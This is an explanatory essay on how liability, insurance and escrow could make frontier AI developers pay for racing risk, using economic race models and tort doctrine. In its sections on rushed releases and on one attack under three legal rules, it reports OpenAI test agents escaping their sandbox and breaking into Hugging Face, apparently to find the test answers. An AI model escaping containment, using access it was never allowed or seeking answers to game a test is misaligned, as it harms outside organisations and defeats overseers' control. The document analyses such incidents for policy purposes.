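# Liability and mandatory insurance as ways to make AI developers price racing risk

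## Why competing AI developers take risks they do not pay for

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to somebody else. Insurance is a contract under which an insurer collects a regular fee, the premium, and pays for certain losses. Lawyers and economists have proposed applying both to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete to release the strongest model first, which leaves less time for testing. If a rushed model causes serious damage, much of it will fall on people who neither built the model nor bought it. The proposals would make the developer pay for that damage, on the theory that a company that expects to pay for a disaster will spend more time preventing one.

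Liability and mandatory insurance target racing risk, the added chance of serious harm that arises because a developer moves faster than it would without rivals. Racing risk is very hard to measure because a developer without rivals would still run some risk, and nobody can observe the same developer both with and without rivals. The conduct that contributes to racing risk is easier to observe, and reporters and researchers have described it in some detail.

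### What a rushed release looks like

Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves (for example, whether it can help with a cyberattack). It also adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and using software to monitor what it does. It then gives access to the model, usually to its own staff first and to customers later.

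AI developers in a hurry can save time by rushing or postponing safety tests and by delaying safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects press reports of leading firms that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Internal safeguards matter because the systems a leading developer runs internally are often stronger than the ones it sells.

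The fullest account of a single case is a New York Times article from September 2026, which appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and, according to the employees, they added no security measures. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

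The emails show that a release date took priority over a security concern. They do not show that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, and it is an inference that competition drove the release date. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security makes that inference, saying OpenAI's security looked like that of a lab more focused on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, puts more of the blame on OpenAI itself, for bad security and sloppy training, though he adds that other developers are not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed escapes. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes security reports seriously and has slowed some of its AI development.

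Developers do sometimes slow down. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. But OpenAI made its decision after the attack on Hugging Face had set off a worldwide argument, so it is thin evidence of what the company would do without public scrutiny. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some of the employees fear executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety. The public cannot identify these employees, and their fears concern decisions that the executives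 have not yet made.

### Harm to outsiders, and the prize for being first

A developer has two separate reasons to move faster than is good for everyone else. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, and the first to succeed gains a reward.

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, a cost that falls on others and so does not affect the decision of the person who causes it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risk, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat this as a typical market failure, in which a company spends less on developing a product than the product costs society. They give the example of AI that helps people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim bears the psychological and social costs, while the developer's finances are unaffected. They add that developers have even less incentive to prevent harm that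 is spread over many people, delayed or hard to trace.

Some harms hurt the developer's own business even without legal liability, so competition pushes developers to reduce them. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present made-up claims as fact. Unreliable answers slow the adoption of AI in areas such as banks' core business. A firm that solved the problem would win customers, so firms put real effort into it.

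It does much less about a rare disaster that hits strangers. In 2025 Trout gave the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Since no customers are harmed, none leave. The attack on Hugging Face the following year came fairly close to his example.

According to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), a developer that gets ahead of its rivals can gain a disproportionate share of the market, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical leverage. A company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor. For a start-up, falling behind can threaten survival. Trout argues that a young company that burns through its investors' money and falls behind will probably have to close or sell to owners who want faster growth.

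Distrust then keeps the firms from slowing down. Friedman writes that they might all prefer a slower pace, but none can be sure that the others would not overtake it if it paused. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who says he dragged his feet on AI until he concluded that it would happen with or without him.

The externality and the prize are separate reasons for a developer to hurry. Even a developer with no rivals would take chances with other people's safety, because other people would bear the loss. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still have a reason to hurry if a rival could reach the market first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bases its mathematical model of the race on the same distinction. Liability addresses the externality but does not change the size of the prize.

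### What it means to price a risk

Pricing a harm means making whoever causes it pay an amount equal to the damage. The English economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea in the 1920s, and the standard example is a tax on pollution. Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of damage to its neighbours for every tonne emitted. Without a tax, the owner can ignore the damage. With a tax of $30 a tonne, the owner will cut every tonne that costs less than $30 to avoid and pay the tax on the rest. To set the tax, the government has to know the damage per tonne, but it does not have to know what filters cost or choose one for the factory.

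Unlike smoke, an AI disaster may never happen, so the developer considers its expected liability cost, which is the chance of causing a harm multiplied by what the developer would actually have to pay for it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. If the developer could never pay more than $1 billion, the expected cost falls to $1 million, however large the damage.

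Pizza delivery is a more everyday example, here with invented numbers. Two shops split a town's orders equally. If only one tells its drivers to speed, it takes $40,000 a year of profit from the other. Speeding also gives a shop a one-in-ten chance each year of injuring a pedestrian, and the injury costs the pedestrian $600,000, so the expected harm is $60,000 a year. As long as pedestrians bear that loss, both shops speed, because a shop that held back would lose $40,000. If the shops had to pay for injuries, speeding would cost each of them an expected $60,000 a year to win or keep $40,000, so each would slow down whatever the other did.

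If the orders at stake are instead worth $100,000 a year, each shop speeds even though it pays for every injury, because losing the orders would cost it more. Since both speed, they split the orders as before, and the town gets the accidents without either shop getting ahead, though customers benefit somewhat from hotter pizza. Paying for all the harm doesn't end the race because the $100,000 is money the shops would take from each other, not new wealth. To stop the speeding, the town would have to charge the shops more than the harm they cause or find some way to reduce the amount at stake.

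### Damages, premiums and money put up in advance

A government could in principle tax AI development as Pigou would have taxed smoke, but it would have to know the chance of a disaster, and nobody has a reliable figure. Court damages avoid this problem because a court measures the harm after it happens and orders the developer to pay. The developer has to estimate the risk beforehand, and is probably the right party to do so, because it knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders often do not. The drawback is that damages come only after the harm, when the developer may no longer have the money to pay them.

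An insurer that may have to pay damages for a developer charges a premium now, based on how risky the developer looks. According to Trout, these premiums in effect bring expected losses forward and spread them over time. A developer that tests more carefully may then pay less, if the insurer can tell the difference. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that the insured party takes less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurers counter this by leaving some of the loss with the customer, inspecting, and refusing to cover firms that ignore their conditions. A company that could never pay a huge judgment has little reason to insure against one, so Trout thinks a legal requirement to carry insurance is necessary.

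The law could also require that capital be at stake before a release. A developer might have to own a minimum amount of assets, or put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and the developer forfeits it if it breaks a stated condition. In a catastrophe bond, investors provide the money and lose it if a defined disaster occurs, but otherwise earn a high rate of interest.

Existing law may already make AI developers pay for some of the harm they cause. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that the civil and criminal liabilities of a lab whose models caused damage would be "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But Bengio and colleagues write that although victims can sue AI companies under ordinary law, it is often difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the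 businesses that build on it and the users. A developer that doubts anyone could prove a case against it will give less weight to the risk of being sued.

### Slowing down without trusting a rival

A voluntary agreement to slow the race would not hold in Gan's model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

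Liability appeals to people who expect agreements to fail in this way. Each firm is liable for the harm it causes, and a rival's cheating does not reduce that liability. Firms do not have to inspect their competitors' data centres or believe their promises. They also do not have to meet, which avoids trouble with competition law. They do have to trust the legislature and the courts to apply the same rule to every competitor. A rival in a country whose courts do not impose this liability would go on as before.

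Even where courts work well, liability may not make a developer pay for all the harm it causes. A firm is judgment-proof when the damages a court could award exceed what it owns. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay a sum like that. Once damages exceed a firm's assets, further harm costs it nothing, so the excess is again an externality.

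Motive is the harder problem, because some reasons for racing may not respond to financial liability of any size. Trout doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. By his own account this is a gut judgment, so it should not carry too much weight. His reason is that the people in charge appear to believe that whoever wins the race will decide the fate of humanity. Governments, too, increasingly treat AI as strategically important. Someone who sees the race this way, and who expects a less careful rival to win otherwise, might accept even a ruinous damages award to get there first.

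## How a damages bill changes the moment of release

Imagine a developer that has finished a new model and can release it now or test it for another quarter. Waiting costs $2 billion in lost profit. If the developer releases now, there is a 1% chance that the model does $1 trillion of harm to other people. Another quarter of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. These figures are made up, since nobody knows the real ones.

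Waiting cuts the expected harm to other people from $10 billion to $5 billion but costs the developer $2 billion in profit. A developer that pays for none of the harm therefore releases now. A developer that has to pay for all of it expects to lose $10 billion by releasing now and $7 billion by waiting ($5 billion in damages and $2 billion in lost profit), so it waits.

Under full liability, the developer would still release the model eventually. Suppose a second quarter of testing would cut the chance of harm only from 0.5% to 0.4%. That would save $1 billion in expected damages but cost another $2 billion in profit, so the developer would release after one quarter. Like the factory owner who pays a tax on smoke, it would take precautions only as long as they cost less than the harm they prevent.

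The developer does not have to expect to pay the whole trillion. Halving a 1% chance of paying $400 billion is worth $2 billion, so a developer that expects to pay more than $400 billion after a disaster will wait, if it could find such a sum at all. With less at stake, it releases immediately, as if it owed nothing. (A developer that could pick any date, instead of now or next quarter, would respond more gradually.)

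The developer's own estimate of the risk matters just as much. If it believes the chance of disaster is 0.1% now and would be 0.05% after more testing, it thinks waiting would save only $0.5 billion in expected damages, so it releases now even though it would have to pay for a disaster in full.

### Adding a rival

A rival makes waiting more expensive. If the quarter's delay cost $8 billion instead of $2 billion, the developer would release now despite having to pay for all the harm. The rival could also cause harm itself, and if it is going to release a risky model anyway, the developer's restraint may protect nobody. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and economists analyze such choices with the mathematics of game theory.

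*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the AI race model that several later ones build on. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a matter of luck, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

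A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could gain by changing only its own. If capability also runs from 0 to 1, enmity is full and no team's capability is known, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

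If a disaster occurs in this model, the winning team loses only its prize. The team never pays for harm to outsiders, so the model cannot show what effect damages would have.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that he revised in May 2026, gives damages a place in the race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for two companies. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each player D, whoever deployed the AI. The follower might get a share of V, but suppose for now that it gets nothing. The expected payoffs are then:

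Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

As an illustration with numbers that are not Tan's, let I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 100, in any unit of money. The leader expects 0.8V, minus 20 for the possible disaster and 10 for the cost of deployment. The follower expects to lose 20 for the possible disaster and gains nothing.

### Why a disaster that hits both players does not slow them

Each player compares leading with following. It expects to lose 20 to the disaster either way, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Leading is better when 0.8V is more than 10, or V is more than 12.5. This value of V is the racing threshold, above which a player deploys so that its rival cannot go first. If the disaster were ten times worse, each player would expect to lose 200, but the threshold would still be 12.5. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

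The leader breaks even when V reaches 37.5, where 0.8V covers both the cost of 10 and its expected disaster loss of 20. Deployment makes the two players better off in total only if V is above 62.5, because the other player also has an expected disaster loss of 20. A planner who cared equally about both players would deploy only above this joint threshold.

When V is between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If V is 25, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20. Each player would rather be the leader, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. A larger D widens the range because it raises the break-even point without changing the racing threshold. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result in a model where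 firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

In Tan's AI race, waiting does not keep a player safe because the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first stays safe as long as the threat of retaliation also deters its enemy. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −20, so with the other numbers unchanged, a country would strike only if V were above 37.5. A more destructive war would raise that threshold.

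The cancellation depends entirely on this assumption. Tan defends it by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the players choose at the outset whether to race, and restraint can last if the expected cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

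Tan's thresholds are values of V, not dates. He assumes that V changes unpredictably and leaves the question of when best to deploy to later research. If V doubled every year, moving the racing threshold from 12.5 to 25 would delay deployment by a year. More time for safety research would also raise π.

### How large the bill has to be

Tan then adds a private liability that only the leader pays. In his equation, the leader pays it if there is a disaster, so its expected cost is the liability multiplied by 1 − π. The liability does not cancel out because the follower's payoff stays the same. A liability of 50 has an expected cost of 10 and raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 25. A liability of 200 has an expected cost of 40 and raises the threshold to 62.5, the joint threshold. Tan calls this the "double liability rule" because 200 is twice D.

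A player should owe 200, twice what the disaster costs each of them. The leader's own loss of 100 doesn't slow it down, because it would lose the same 100 if its rival deployed. The liability has to make up for this missing deterrent as well as for the rival's loss of 100.

Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is most useful for severe disasters that people would survive, and points out that even a small liability raises the racing threshold somewhat. He also argues that liability could help prevent disasters that nobody would survive, because developers cannot tell in advance which kind a failure would cause, so the care they take to avoid a bill for a survivable disaster will reduce the risk of the other kind too. This is plausible when both would come from the same fault. But a developer that expected most failures to leave no court to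 enforce the bill would have little reason to worry about it.

Tan says that a leader who expects to dominate its rival completely may still find the prize worth the liability. He therefore suggests sharing the prize as well. If the follower received 40% of V in the example, the racing threshold would be 62.5 even without liability.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) had already added a shared prize to the model of Armstrong and colleagues by having the winner give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every team values those causes as highly as its own victory, winning is better than losing by only half as much. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner then chooses twice as much safety, up to the maximum. But the promise takes effect only if all the competitors sign it, so it needs the kind of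 agreement between rivals that liability is supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the leader pays, and who gets the money

Tan's description of the liability does not match his equation. He writes that a player would put up the money before deployment, for example through a catastrophe bond or in escrow, and forfeit the money by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The player would lose the money whether or not a disaster followed. In the equation, the leader loses the money only if there is a disaster.

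A payment of 50 raises the racing threshold to 75 if the leader is certain to lose the money, but to 25 if the leader pays only after a disaster. Raising it to the joint threshold of 62.5 takes a guaranteed forfeit of 40 or a payment of 200 that depends on a disaster. Tan does not give the figures for a guaranteed forfeit, but they follow from his equations. A guaranteed forfeit is also easier to finance, and nobody has to collect it after a catastrophe.

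It also differs from liability in that it is, in effect, a licensing system with a fine for anyone who ignores it. A player with a safety certificate forfeits nothing, so its racing threshold is still 12.5 if its AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The only thing that slows it down is the certifier's refusal to approve an AI with a 20% chance of disaster.

Tan's equations also leave out who receives the damages. Courts normally award damages to victims, and the follower is a victim of the disaster. If the leader had to pay the follower, a liability of 100 would be enough to raise the racing threshold to 62.5. This calculation is not in Tan's paper, but it only requires adding the payment to the follower's payoff. The follower expects to lose 20 in the disaster and receive 20 in damages, so its payoff is 0. The leader expects to lose 20 in the disaster, pay 20 in damages and spend 10 on deployment,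 so it needs V to be at least 62.5.

Damages equal to the victim's loss therefore have the same effect as Tan's double liability, because each unit the leader pays the follower makes leading worse and following better. Compensation also makes waiting safe, as it is in the nuclear standoff. Under double liability, a player that deploys when V is 62.5 still expects to lose 20, and it deploys because it would expect to lose just as much by following. A follower that expects compensation does not face that loss. All this assumes that the follower survives, that the leader can pay and that a court would treat a competitor as a victim.

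The table shows the racing threshold under each arrangement, calculated from Tan's equations with I at 10, D at 100 and no share for the follower. The last column shows what happens if new tests reveal that the AI has only a 50% chance of being safe.

| What the leader pays | Racing threshold, 80% chance of safety | Racing threshold, 50% chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 20 |
| 50, if there is a disaster | 25 | 70 |
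| 200, if there is a disaster | 62.5 | 220 |
| 100 to the follower, if there is a disaster | 62.5 | 220 |
| 40, in every case | 62.5 | 100 |
| *Joint threshold, for comparison* | *62.5* | *220* |

A player that pays nothing barely reacts to the bad test results. If it owes 200 after a disaster, or 100 to the follower, its racing threshold rises to 220, matching the joint threshold. A forfeit of 40, paid with certainty, was right for an 80% chance of safety but is much too small for a 50% chance. A regulator would have to keep adjusting the forfeit, whereas expected damages adjust automatically if the player judges its test results honestly.

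The last column also bears on Tan's claim that warning shots, meaning limited disasters that alarm everyone, would not slow the race. He argues that a warning shot would only convince the players that D is larger, and D cancels out. But it might also convince them that their AI is less likely to be safe, which would give them a strong reason to wait if they were liable for damages.

Tan's planner counts losses only for the two players. If the disaster also cost the rest of the world 800, the joint threshold would be 262.5, and the leader would have to owe 1,000 under a rule like Tan's, or 900 if it paid damages to the follower and everyone else. The liability is "double" only because the model has two victims. The planner also ignores what outsiders would gain from safe AI, and counting those gains would lower the threshold. The benchmark in Gan's model also leaves out outsiders' losses and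 gains.

### Models that reach different conclusions

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, disagree with Tan about shared disasters, finding that a high enough risk rules out racing. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they can either keep racing or settle into "pacing", in which they develop AI no faster than safety research allows. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

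The two papers differ because they make different assumptions about what happens when a firm holds back. In Tan's model, a follower that holds back still suffers the disaster, because its rival deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause, see that its rival has paused too, and escape the disaster, so their model fits developers that can watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to maintain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. Frontier developers do keep stronger systems inside the company than they sell, which makes the real race somewhat closer to Tan's model.

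Fudenberg and Koh do not include damages in their equations, but they remark in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore some of society's losses. Extending their equations with made-up figures gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace, and that racing carries a constant risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Both firms do better by pacing if that risk is above 5% a year. If each firm also had to pay damages equal to its own losses, that threshold would fall to 2.5%. However, a firm whose profits had ended could pay only if it had set the money aside beforehand. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms might also go on racing because each expected the other to.

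An older model suggests that taking away a reckless firm's winnings would not be enough. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), unsafe players move faster than safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, and players tend to copy whoever is doing well. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large and close, everyone would be better off playing safe once the chance of a setback is above 33%. But players turn to safety only when it is above 78%. Between those figures, they all rush and do worse than if they had all played safe.

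A firm that owns nothing but its winnings can lose no more than those winnings. In this model, the threat of losing them works only when a setback is very likely, but the developer at the start of this section faced a 1% chance of disaster. To deter a firm from taking a small risk of a huge harm, the bill has to be much larger than the firm's potential gain. Han and colleagues report the same thresholds when the setback also hits the other players, so their result, unlike Tan's, does not depend on who suffers the loss.

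Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at companies that buy access to a language model and use it to serve customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of these mistakes, so an agency whose chatbot makes fewer of them has lower costs and can take business from the others. As a result, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The company that provides the model may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its access fees.

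In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and finds similar results, probably because the provider and the agencies bargain over the access fee and can use it to shift accident costs between them. Who is formally liable matters less when everyone who might be liable is party to the same contract. But a stranger harmed in a catastrophe has no contract with anyone in the chain. Tsoy explicitly leaves catastrophes out, so the model does not contradict Tan's. It supports Trout's point that market pressure already deals with errors like hallucination.

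Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, starts from Tan's equations but objects that Tan's remedies need an authority to impose them, and no government has authority over both the United States and China. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which a "matchmaker" arranges deals between AI labs to share computing power, data or designs, and charges a fee for each deal. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, equal to the extra expected harm from the faster progress that the deal makes possible. The matchmaker spends the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

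According to Kapelko, the labs would pay the fee because it is less than both the cost of arranging a deal themselves and their gain from working together. But the fee grows with the size of the possible disaster, D, while the gain does not. Suppose a deal would be worth 5 to the labs and would lower the chance of a safe deployment by two percentage points. If D is 100, the fee is 2 and the labs sign. If D is 1,000, the fee is 20 and they refuse. They then keep racing separately and pay nothing, because the matchmaker charges only for cooperation. Kapelko expects the gain to exceed the fee comfortably, but this is least likely where the disaster would be worst.

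The scheme also relies on research to do what liability does in Tan's model, and it does not raise the racing threshold. Research makes AI safer until a player no longer expects to lose by deploying it. If the follower gets 5% of the prize and the other numbers are the same as before, the chance of safety has to reach 99.4%. If the follower gets nothing, it has to reach 100%.

Some alignment research also makes AI more capable, which speeds up the race that the fees are meant to make safer. If more than a certain share of the matchmaker's spending goes to such research, safety work cannot catch up however many deals the labs sign, and the matchmaker has to fund different research. Kapelko calculates this share.

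## Strict liability, negligence and what developers can be made to pay today

In Tan's model, a developer that causes a disaster is automatically charged for it. In practice, a victim has to sue, and a court has to find the developer liable under some legal rule. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Product liability, the law on defective goods, combines elements of both.

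### One attack under three rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the reconstruction of what followed by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent escaped the closed test environment, apparently guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's own software. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions over five days. They found that the intruder had read five datasets and reported no effect on the rest of the customers' material. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, outside researchers counted about 700 agents in the attack.

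If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in negligence for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, it would have had to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and so caused its loss. The evidence about care is unusually good, because OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face's flaws let the agents in, which in most states would reduce the damages. It could also have replied that Hugging Face lost only money, since much of the cost of a break-in is staff time. American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes no physical injury or property damage.

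Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product. For design defects, many American courts require the victim to describe a reasonable alternative design. Hugging Face could propose an agent that stops at the edge of its sandbox, but it would first have to show that OpenAI's agent was a product. According to *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and so has a side in the dispute, courts are unsure whether AI models are products. Hugging Face would find this harder to show than most claimants, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never sold.

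American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. They ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains very risky even with reasonable care. If testing these agents qualified, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost, and OpenAI's monitoring would be irrelevant.

Whether the tests would qualify as abnormally dangerous depends on why the agents escaped. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame a misconfigured test environment. If they are right, reasonable care would have prevented the attack, so negligence is the natural rule. But if nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, a company could do everything its rivals do and still cause the harm. OpenAI's spokesman has said that every major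 AI lab has identified the same challenge. That helps OpenAI defend itself against a negligence claim, but it is also close to an admission that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

### Care and activity

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, examining their tests and safeguards but probably not their decision to train and release a model that nobody fully understands.

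The economist Steven Shavell worked out the theory in a 1980 paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, which distinguishes between an injurer's care, such as how slowly someone drives, and their level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Even careful drivers have some accidents. Under negligence they don't pay for these, so the law gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability they do pay, so they skip trips that are worth less to them than the risk those trips impose on others.

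An AI developer's decision to release a model is a decision about activity level. The developer in the previous section has a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and another quarter of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. Suppose the model would earn $6 billion if released now and $4 billion if released after the extra testing, and that the developer could pay any damages. The table shows its expected profit after damages, in billions of dollars.

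| Decision | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Test for a quarter, then release | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no liability, the developer releases the model now. Under negligence, it tests first, because the test costs $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so skipping it would be unreasonable. It then releases the model despite the remaining 0.5% chance of disaster, because it has taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would still expect to lose $1 billion by releasing the model after the test, so it waits until it finds a better way to make the model safe.

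Strict liability works this well only if victims cannot do much to protect themselves. Shavell also pointed out that victims who always get full compensation have less reason to limit their own risky activity. Hugging Face, whose software had flaws, is a small example of a victim whose own precautions matter. The usual solution is to reduce a careless victim's damages, which strict liability also allows.

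### Why custom is a weak standard in a race

The negligence column assumes that the court compares the cost of the test with the harm it would prevent. According to Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues' *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts often look at customs and standards instead. A standard of care based on custom falls when the whole industry speeds up. If none of the developer's rivals runs the extra quarter of tests, and the court accepts their practice as reasonable, the developer can release now, earn $6 billion and owe nothing, as it could with no liability.

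A court can find a company negligent even if it followed industry custom. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal weight, since a court can use them to decide what is reasonable even if most companies ignore them.

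This works best when the missing precaution is cheap and well understood, as a radio was. The monitoring that OpenAI's researchers wanted may be of this kind. It helps less when nobody knows what would have worked. Weil quotes a letter from Anthropic to California lawmakers that describes best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". A victim can't easily prove that a developer should have used a method that did not exist. Waiting until it did might have been the reasonable course, but the court would then have to decide whether the developer should have gone ahead with the activity, a question it prefers to avoid.

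### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that courts can and should treat the creation of powerful AI that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous. The developer would then be liable for all foreseeable harms that come from what makes the activity dangerous, whether or not it followed best practice.

His main reason is that developers know their own models better than regulators do. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has to find out for itself which precautions work, and may find that none is good enough. Under a best-practice standard, it could stop looking once it had done what everyone else does.

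During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, Anthropic proposed in a letter that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster. Weil argued that this leaves out the most important case, in which a developer uses the best known safeguards and the model still helps someone shut down a city's power grid.

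#### When a criminal uses the model

In another of Weil's examples, a developer does all the standard tests, and then someone tricks the released model into running a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable in negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would not hold. Some people would say it should not be liable, because the scammer did the harm. Courts sometimes treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between a company and a victim.

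Kierans and colleagues say that a nuclear operator remains responsible for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate, and they want the same rule for AI companies. Weil contrasts AI with guns, whose makers are largely protected by a 2005 federal law. He says a gun that works for home defence also works for murder, whereas an AI developer can try to block harmful uses and keep the useful ones. Developers can only partly separate the two, because much of what helps a security team find flaws in its own software also helps an attacker.

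Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of proving causation either. Suppose criminals with access to a model commit five large frauds a year, and would have committed four without it. The model caused one of the five, but nobody can tell which. In an ordinary civil case, each victim has to show that the model probably caused the fraud against them. The chance is only one in five, so all five lose and the developer pays nothing. If the criminals would have committed only two frauds without the model, the chance is three in five. All five victims could then win, and the developer would pay for five frauds when its model caused three.

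#### The burden on useful products

Critics also fear that strict liability would keep useful models off the market. Weil replies that if a model's benefits are much greater than its risks, the developer and its customers can afford to pay for the harm, through higher prices if necessary. He argues that liability would slow a release only when the expected harm was close to the benefits, and he thinks caution is right then. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that strict liability merely makes developers pay for the harm they cause and the risks they create.

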